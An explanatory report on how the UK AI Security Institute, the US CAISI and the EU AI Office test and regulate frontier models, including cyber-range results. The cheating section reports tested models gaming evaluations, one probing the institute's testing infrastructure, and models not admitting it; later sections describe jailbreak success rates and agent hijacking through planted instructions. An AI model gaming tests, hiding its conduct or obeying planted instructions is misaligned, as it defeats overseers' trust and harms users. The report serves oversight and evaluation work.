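# How AI safety institutes and EU bodies produce guidance, standards and evaluations, and how outside researchers contribute

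## The bodies, their powers and the documents they produce

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence models and study how to make them safer. The first were set up in late 2023, after large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to produce language and computer code, had improved so fast that several governments wanted their own technical staff to examine them. In the European Union, similar work is done by a regulator, the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and supervises the developers of such models under the AI Act, a 2024 law. These bodies publish test results, write guidance on how to test and secure models, contribute to technical standards and support research. The most important for this report are the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the American Center for AI Standards and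 Innovation (CAISI) and the European AI Office.

What each of the three bodies can obtain from a developer also matters to outside researchers, meaning academics, non-profit groups and independent experts who work for neither the government body nor the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how most outside assessment relies on public information and publicly available products. When a developer gives an assessor non-public material, it usually does so under a custom contract whose terms are rarely public, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A government body may get more access, depending on its mandate.

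### The AI Security Institute in London

The British government set up its institute in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park, from a task force created earlier that year. The AI Security Institute describes itself on its website as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No act of Parliament sets out its tasks or gives it powers over companies.

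UK AISI cannot order a developer to hand over a model, postpone a release or publish a result. Developers give it access voluntarily, in some cases under a written understanding, such as the one it has with Google DeepMind on research. The institute tests leading models before release and advertises "priority access to top models" when recruiting, but a developer could withdraw that access without breaking any law. The institute does not need consent to test open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. It has compared the cyber capabilities of two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed models.

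The UK's AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. When the government changed the name, it announced a narrower focus on the risk that AI will help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It added a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's legal position did not change. Its research seems to have changed less than its name, since it still lists alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) and control (limiting the damage if it does not) among its tasks, and its homepage features a large study of how chatbots persuade people.

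### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation in Washington

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST is a measurement laboratory, not a regulator. It dates from 1901, keeps the country's official time and has long worked on data encryption standards, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. Congress passed no law creating the institute, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

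In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits a September 2026 executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Much of the centre's published work still carries the name CAISI.

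The American renaming in 2025 changed the mandate more than the British one did. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* calls it a pivot away from "safety", and the word does not appear in the focus areas that NIST (2026) presented in March. These are the adoption of AI across the American economy, conditions abroad that favour American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries. Lutnick also made CAISI the main government contact for companies that want testing, joint research or best practices for commercial AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 names NIST in more than 25 of its 90-odd actions. One is to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and another is to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary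 guide for organisations that use AI. CAISI still tests whether models help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons.

Like UK AISI, CAISI has no legal power to compel developers, and it works through two types of agreement. Under one type, a memorandum of understanding, a developer gives CAISI access to models before and after release, a confidential channel for results, and a waiver of its terms of service so that CAISI staff can try to break the models' safeguards. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements of this kind with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, and developers had often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. Developers also benefit from the agreements because they learn about weaknesses in private.

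The second type is the research agreement, or CRADA, under which a federal laboratory and an outside body do research together. It is one of the few formal ways for outside researchers to take part. NIST lists CRADAs or data transfer agreements with METR (a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do), the policy institute RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Illinois and the company Scale AI. CAISI gets private benchmarks and proprietary data from such partners and can share improved benchmarks in return. More than 290 further organisations take part through a consortium, which dropped "Safety" from its own name in May 2026. It is hard to establish what those members have contributed because, as FedScoop notes, NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

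CAISI lost two directors and stopped publishing its research in 2026, and its place in the Department of Commerce has become less certain. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) cites two former officials who describe a new, informal reporting line to a White House office.

### The European AI Office

The Commission created the AI Office by a decision of January 2024, some months before the AI Act became law. The Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, and its structure was due to start work on 16 June 2024 (Bonini, 2024). It has kept its name. Its task under the Act is to supervise providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning companies that develop a model, or have one developed, and put it on the European market. The Commission formally holds the powers and acts through the Office, according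 to WSGR's law firm notice *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the powers to enforce them since 2 August 2026. They work as a sequence:

- The Office can send a provider an information request, a formal demand for documents and for whatever else it needs to check compliance.
- If the answers do not suffice, it can evaluate the model itself and require access for that purpose. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes this step as an escalation from the first.
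- It can demand that the provider reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model, powers that tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* sets out on the basis of reporting by Politico.
- It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion the ceiling would be €600 million.

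Before August 2026 the AI Office, much like the bodies in London and Washington, could not require developers to give it access to their models. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that access would become mandatory only in August 2026. The Office sent its first information requests late that month.

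A further law, the Digital Omnibus, has clarified and widened the Office's role since 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Office now also supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

Some EU lawmakers and the Commission disagree about how early in a model's life the powers begin. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, argue that the rules do not cover research, testing and development. The Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier replied in The New Indian Express that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. This matters because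 the security incidents of summer 2026, in which models attacked other companies' computers, happened during tests. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so the Commission's reading could be challenged, and a court would have to settle the question.

Two bodies required by law bring in outside expertise: a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which supports the Office and the national authorities, and an advisory forum, which includes companies, academia and civil society. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the Office's complaint channels: one for the public about AI systems, one for whistleblowers who work with providers, and one for companies that build on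 somebody else's model. None of these is designed for researchers who find a fault in a model.

### Which models fall under the European rules

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and can go into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT and Gemini qualify, but a model that only detects tumours in scans does not. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The requirements are lighter for models released under free and open-source licences.

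Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, these risks include cyberattacks, models that escape human control, large-scale manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, and models that contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or accidents. Providers must evaluate such models, including through simulated attacks. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

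Somebody has to decide which models these are, and the Act starts from a number. It presumes systemic risk when the computation that went into training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, that is, ten million billion billion single steps of arithmetic. A common approximation shows where the line falls:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The factor 6 comes from about two operations for each parameter and token to compute the model's prediction, plus about four to correct the parameters afterwards. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text takes 3.6 × 10^25, well above it.

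A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may then argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it must prove this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert (a formal warning from the scientific panel). It can change the threshold by a delegated act, without a new law.

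Training computation is a useful criterion because a developer can estimate it before training ends, when nobody can yet test the model. But it is a crude measure of danger, because better data, or more computation at the time of use, can make a small model as capable as an older large one. This is why the power to designate models individually exists.

### Staff and money

Sources differ on how many staff the AI Office has. The European Commission's *European AI Office* gives more than 125, a figure that also appeared in press reports in October 2026. It is probably out of date, since Virkkunen had already spoken of more than 140 in June, and *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official's figure of 145. For the AI safety unit, which evaluates models, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*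 (Stan, 2026) reports 36 people, tportal 37, Soares 38 and Virkkunen more than 40. These differences are minor. Somewhat under a third of the Office works on the most capable models, while other units deal with robotics, health and the promotion of AI. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025.

The Commission wants 38 more posts for enforcement. Fortune (2026) reported that this expansion was already under way, but according to Soares it was a proposal that depended on the 2027 EU budget. Parliament has since adopted that budget, though this does not show that the posts exist. Euronews (2024) reported that in early 2024 the Commission told member states its long-term budget had no additional money for the Office. The Commission planned to recruit 80 people and transfer 20 from its own services.

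The other two bodies, CAISI and UK AISI, are usually compared by budget. ABC News puts CAISI's at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* gives UK AISI about £66 million a year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, which roughly agrees with ABC's ratio. The column also mentions £240 million from the government in 2025. That sum is more than three times the annual amount, so it must cover several years, and comparing it with CAISI's annual $10 million would give a badly wrong ratio. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, but The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* does not give the period it covers, so an annual budget cannot yet be calculated from it either.

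Even the one-to-eight ratio may not compare like with like. CAISI chairs a task force through which the Departments of Energy, War and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health contribute specialists to its evaluations, and the $10 million presumably excludes their time. UK AISI runs grant programmes as well as doing laboratory work. It reports "over 100 technical staff", which excludes administrators and policy people, whereas the AI Office's total includes lawyers and assistants. The gap between UK AISI and CAISI is large on any reading, but ranking all three bodies by size would mean little.

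### Institutes in other countries

Several other governments have founded institutes modelled on the British and American ones, mostly inside an existing agency or research centre. The table lists their names and hosts at founding.

| Country | Institute | Set up | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency |
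| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Federal ministry of innovation, with two research organisations |
| France | INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security | January 2025 | A federation of existing public bodies under two government departments, without legal personality of its own |
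| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |

None of the six had regulatory powers when it was founded. They and the three larger bodies belong to an international network that has run joint tests. The Canadian institute also abbreviates its name to CAISI.

### Evaluations, guidelines, codes and standards

The bodies produce four kinds of output, and their legal weight differs a good deal.

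An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. When UK AISI or CAISI finds a weakness, the developer decides whether to repair it; the term in the American agreements is "voluntary product improvements". An evaluation by the AI Office can use the same tasks and scoring, but the provider is required to allow it, and the result can lead to an order or a fine.

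Guidelines recommend a practice or interpret a rule, and create no legal duty of their own. NIST's draft on automated evaluations, AI 800-2, recommends ways for evaluators to make their results valid and reproducible, and following it is voluntary. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models set out how the Commission intends to interpret providers' duties under the AI Act. Courts may interpret the Act differently, but a provider that departs from the guidelines should expect to have to explain why.

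Under the AI Act, a code of practice is a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they meet their legal duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code for general-purpose models. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign any of it. Meta has the same legal duties as the others and must show by other means that it meets them.

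Harmonised standards are the most technical of the four. The Commission requests them from the European standards organisations, and committees of experts write them. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat the company as meeting the legal requirement the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that chooses another route must prove for itself that its solution meets the law. This is expensive, so in practice most companies follow the standard. The AI Act relies on these standards mainly for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. American standards have no such effect under the Act. NIST writes early texts called "zero drafts" and plans to submit them to private standards organisations, whose members then decide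 what to do with them.

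## How the UK institute tests a model's cyber capabilities

Since 2023, UK AISI has been testing how well language models can break into computer systems. Its staff first asked chatbots questions, then gave models short hacking exercises, and now build simulated company networks for them to attack. The institute depends on outside help at every stage, from getting the developer's consent to publishing the report.

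### Access and the choice of tasks

An evaluation begins when a developer agrees to hand over a model. On its blog, UK AISI describes voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind from December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026 that includes testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model. In 2024, UK AISI listed occasions for testing a model, including when a model beat all earlier ones on general benchmarks, when a model changed significantly after release (for example, by being connected to web search), and when outside research made it possible to get more capability from an existing model.

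The arrangement with the developer also determines whether the institute can test a model without its usual filters. Companies normally release their models with classifiers, which are filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute, as a trusted testing partner, can switch these off. It does so to find out the most that a model can do. The results are therefore closer to what someone who had bypassed the filters could do, and do not measure how much help a member of the public could get from the same model with its filters on.

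Many of the tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, a common format in security training. The model has to find a hidden string of characters, the "flag", by exploiting a weakness in a small system. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, as UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports.

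These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion combines dozens of steps across many machines. The institute tests these longer sequences in cyber ranges, simulated networks where the model must get from a starting point to a distant goal.

### How much computing a model may use

Evaluators usually stop a model that has not yet succeeded after a set number of tokens or turns (rounds of action and response). This limit keeps tests affordable. For a long time it hardly affected the results, because older models got stuck early and gained little from continuing.

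That stopped being true with the models of November 2025. UK AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, each took part of their own private task collection and ran older and newer models on it with unusually high limits: 50 million tokens per attempt at the institute and 1,000 turns at Irregular. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

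success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens per attempt)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the set of tasks, and b is the gain in success rate from each doubling of the budget. In the institute's example, a model succeeds in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4 percentage points. Evaluators would have to double the budget again, to 100 million tokens, to gain another 5.4 points. A single attempt at the 50-million limit cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60, but a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several attempts at each.

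To help choose the limit, Irregular also proposed measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. The figure is high when the budget is very small, because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as a larger budget lets more attempts succeed, then rises again once the extra tokens go mainly into attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. The budget at which the figure is lowest is a sensible limit for estimating what a successful attack would cost, although a model may still solve a few harder tasks with a larger budget.

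UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the work to software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. The researchers found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would need for the same task, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs between about 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The best recent models could complete narrow cyber tasks of roughly two hours with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of 14 hours when given 50 million. For models released over the past year, the measured trend in progress was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

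More computing does not help on every task. On the healthcare benchmark HealthBench, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The researchers think that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. Results from METR suggest that the gains may not continue for all software tasks either. The evidence for cyber tasks is fairly good, because two organisations found the same pattern on separate sets of tasks. UK AISI now tests at several budgets and reports how the results vary. It is also trying to define a minimum budget, below which testers would learn little from a model's failure.

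### Attempts, scores and cheating

A model may solve a task once and fail at it the next time, with exactly the same instructions, so the testers repeat each task. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, written by institute staff, describes pass rates as the main statistic in the institute's pre-deployment evaluations. The usual form is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of passing a task is:

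pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time. Counting that as a pass suits a question about danger, since an attacker can also try ten times. It is a poor measure of reliability, however. For its cyber ranges, the institute reports how many attempts succeeded and how far the others got. Ten attempts still leave considerable statistical uncertainty.

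A pass is also invalid if the model cheated. UK AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or breaks its rules, even if there was no intent to deceive. To detect cheating, staff built an automated monitor, a language model that reads the full record of another model's reasoning and actions and labels the suspicious ones. They revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on cases that people had found by hand.

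UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported in July 2026 that every model the institute examined had attempted to cheat in some of its runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the monitor misses some cases. The measured rates did not rise or fall consistently with capability, so the researchers suspected that how a developer trains a model matters a lot.

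Common methods were searching the internet for solutions and probing the testing software for the answer. In one evaluation that a configuration mistake had made unsolvable, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

When asked about their conduct, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often contained no mention of the cheating. The researchers could not check this for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because they did not have full access to those models' reasoning. A testing partner can therefore have permission to switch off a model's filters and still lack information it needs.

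Staff therefore read transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation the institute publishes. They say that, to the best of their knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated the published results, but they acknowledge that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Reading the transcripts takes time, which is short when a developer is about to release a model. According to UK AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

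### "The Last Ones"

The range called "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, completing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Much of that lead came from the three complete attempts. They account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

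GPT-5.5 soon finished the range too, in 2 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. In April, Mythos Preview had failed on another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck among the ordinary computers in that range, so we can infer little from this result about its ability to attack industrial systems.

"The Last Ones" is an easier target than many real networks. Nobody defends it, it lacks common defensive software, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once given access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. It expected undefended ranges to soon be too easy to tell the best models apart, and announced that it would build harder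 ones.

### "Zero Energy"

The institute spent five months designing, building and securing "Zero Energy", the hardest of the new ranges. It represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for office work, administration and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and endpoint protection, software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack. The designers planned no route through the network, so a model had to find weaknesses that they did not know about. They told the models to gain administrative control of the research area and gave them no further guidance.

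UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) covers three OpenAI models, all tested with their cyber safeguards disabled. The table combines run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* with times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
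|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some headlines gave that run's time, rounded to five hours, as the time the model needed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The models solved the range the first time the institute used it.

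The staff also saw behaviour from the two Astra models that they had not seen on earlier ranges. The models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar services, tested them by experiment, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute therefore suspects a more general improvement in solving problems independently, though it has so far reported the behaviour on one range and in models from one developer.

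The tests are much weaker evidence about attacks on real companies. The endpoint protection ran automatically, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the models' actions. The testers had turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well inside the simulation, and the software lacked security updates released from September 2026 onward. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on.

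The main caveat is that the range's router was misconfigured, which let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they had no login credentials. The designers had intended the models to start outside the company's internal network and break into its external machines first. The runs therefore show what the models can do once someone has gained a foothold, but not whether they could gain one themselves. The institute plans to fix the mistake and test models starting both outside and inside the network. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same advantage, in which case the mistake does not explain why it failed where the newer models succeeded.

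UK AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" in a blog post that The Jakarta Post quotes. Models could do better with improved supporting software, a larger budget or a human partner. But the results are a floor only for the part of the attack that the models carried out, not for a complete attack from outside, which no model had to make.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports the views of Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency. He said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest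 models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

### What outsiders contributed

SpecterOps, an American security company, had the most direct influence on the ranges. It helped build "Zero Energy", and its page *Cyber Ranges for AI* includes the institute's thanks for "designing and building" the ranges used in the institute's earlier study of multi-step attacks. The page advertises the company's services, but the thanks are consistent with what Help Net Security reports about the newer range. SpecterOps is a commercial contractor, so its role does not show that independent researchers can contribute.

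Irregular ran parallel tests on tasks that the institute had not written, which made it less likely that the effect of larger budgets came from some peculiarity of the institute's own tasks. It also supplied the measure of cost per success. The institute's later practice of testing at several budgets builds partly on this joint work, although the institute's own larger study came in between. METR provided data for the finding on human time and tokens. The tasks behind that finding include 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cyber tasks from UK AISI.

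The NCSC, which like the institute is part of the government, advised on the harder ranges and helped review the security architecture of "Zero Energy". On the day the result came out, the NCSC published advice based on it, telling organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Haigh added that models with published weights trail the leading ones by four to six months, so comparable abilities would probably be freely available during 2027. He acknowledged that the protective measures were not new but said they had become more urgent.

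"Zero Energy" lists the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team as its author and credits no university researcher. Academics do work with the institute on other subjects. For example, the Alan Turing Institute joined it and Anthropic in a study of how attackers could corrupt training data. But there is no evidence that academics have influenced the method or results of its cyber testing. They would also find it hard to repeat the work, because they would need both the private ranges and versions of the models without safeguards.

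### The interruption of access in September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners but not to UK AISI. This was the first time the institute had not helped test an Anthropic model before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

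On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes a senior American official, who explained that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, and OpenAI declined to comment. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 is consistent with the request, but the company never publicly gave the request as its reason.

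British ministers negotiated, and in October Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, announced that the institute would again be able to test the most powerful models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's report of the reversal on 11 October. By then, the institute had been without at least one leading model for almost six weeks, since the release of Mythos 5.1.

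Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan, speaking for the British government, said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He was still very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation. The December report on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that OpenAI, at least, was giving the institute an advanced model without its usual safeguards.

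### Should the institute have a legal right of access?

Parliament could give the institute a legal right to the access it now requests, and some British politicians have been pressing for stricter rules on American developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's pre-deployment evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, so losing access would do practical harm.

A right of access could also improve the tests that do take place. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. A law could require developers to supply the full reasoning that the institute lacked for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. It would apply equally to all developers, so none could avoid scrutiny by cooperating less than its competitors. The institute could also publish unwelcome results more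 easily, because the developer could not respond by withholding its next model. There is no evidence that UK AISI has softened a report to keep its access, but any tester that depends on a developer's goodwill has a motive to do so.

A British law would probably not have prevented the September interruption. The obstacle was a request from the American government to American companies, and a legal duty in Britain would have subjected those companies to incompatible demands from two governments. They could have avoided the British duty by not offering the model in Britain. Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, so a British law covering models on the British market, as the EU's rules cover models on the European market, would not have applied to it.

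Legal compulsion might also reduce the cooperation the institute gets now. De Zoete describes daily conversations with developers and "trusted relationships", and companies have voluntarily supplied unreleased models and let the institute switch off their filters. A company facing a legal demand may hand over only what the law specifies and have its lawyers argue about the rest. American officials might also be more reluctant to let powerful models leave the country if a foreign authority could demand them, particularly after the July 2026 test in which agents under the institute's supervision targeted real people and organisations online.

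A legal right would give the institute a remedy it now lacks if developers began to hold back models they sell in Britain. It would add little if the American government held models back, because Britain would then need an agreement with Washington. The events of September mostly involved the American government, so they are a weaker argument for legislation than they seemed at the time.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose making the institute less dependent on early access to models. They suggest that it do more research on problems such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions, and that it help British testing companies become trusted providers, partly through Inspect, its free evaluation software. This work would continue if a developer or a foreign government withheld a model, but it could not replace tests such as "Zero Energy", for which the institute needs the newest models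 with their safeguards off.

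## US government evaluations of Chinese models and the halt in publication

UK AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra without its filters only because OpenAI agreed. The US centre, CAISI, has published mainly on open-weight models from Chinese companies, which it can test without the developers' consent. CAISI published at least five reports on Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, then stopped issuing public reports, in a year when it lost two directors and drew closer to the White House.

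### DeepSeek in September 2025

The first report compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American ones on performance, cost, security, political bias and adoption. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and others it had built with universities and federal agencies.

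The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, but the gap varied a lot. In a December 2025 report on the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI republished scores of 89.8% for GPT-5 and 89.0% for V3.1 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and V3.1 scored 40.0%.

GPT-5 mini also cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's models for similar results, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Meanwhile, downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000%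 since January 2025.

MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* notes that CAISI called the results preliminary and said they did not endorse any developer. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", although its evidence on foreign AI came from tests of three models made by one company.

### Measuring how easily an agent is hijacked

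The report covers AI agents, programs in which a model uses tools such as email to complete a task. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The attack can work because the model receives its user's instructions and the outside material as one input, with no firm boundary between them.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from January 2025, explains how to test for this. It uses AgentDojo, a free framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. The tester gives the agent a harmless task in a simulated office, bank, travel service or chat program and plants an attack in the data it has to read. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task:

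attack success rate = scenarios in which the agent completes the attacker's task ÷ all scenarios tested

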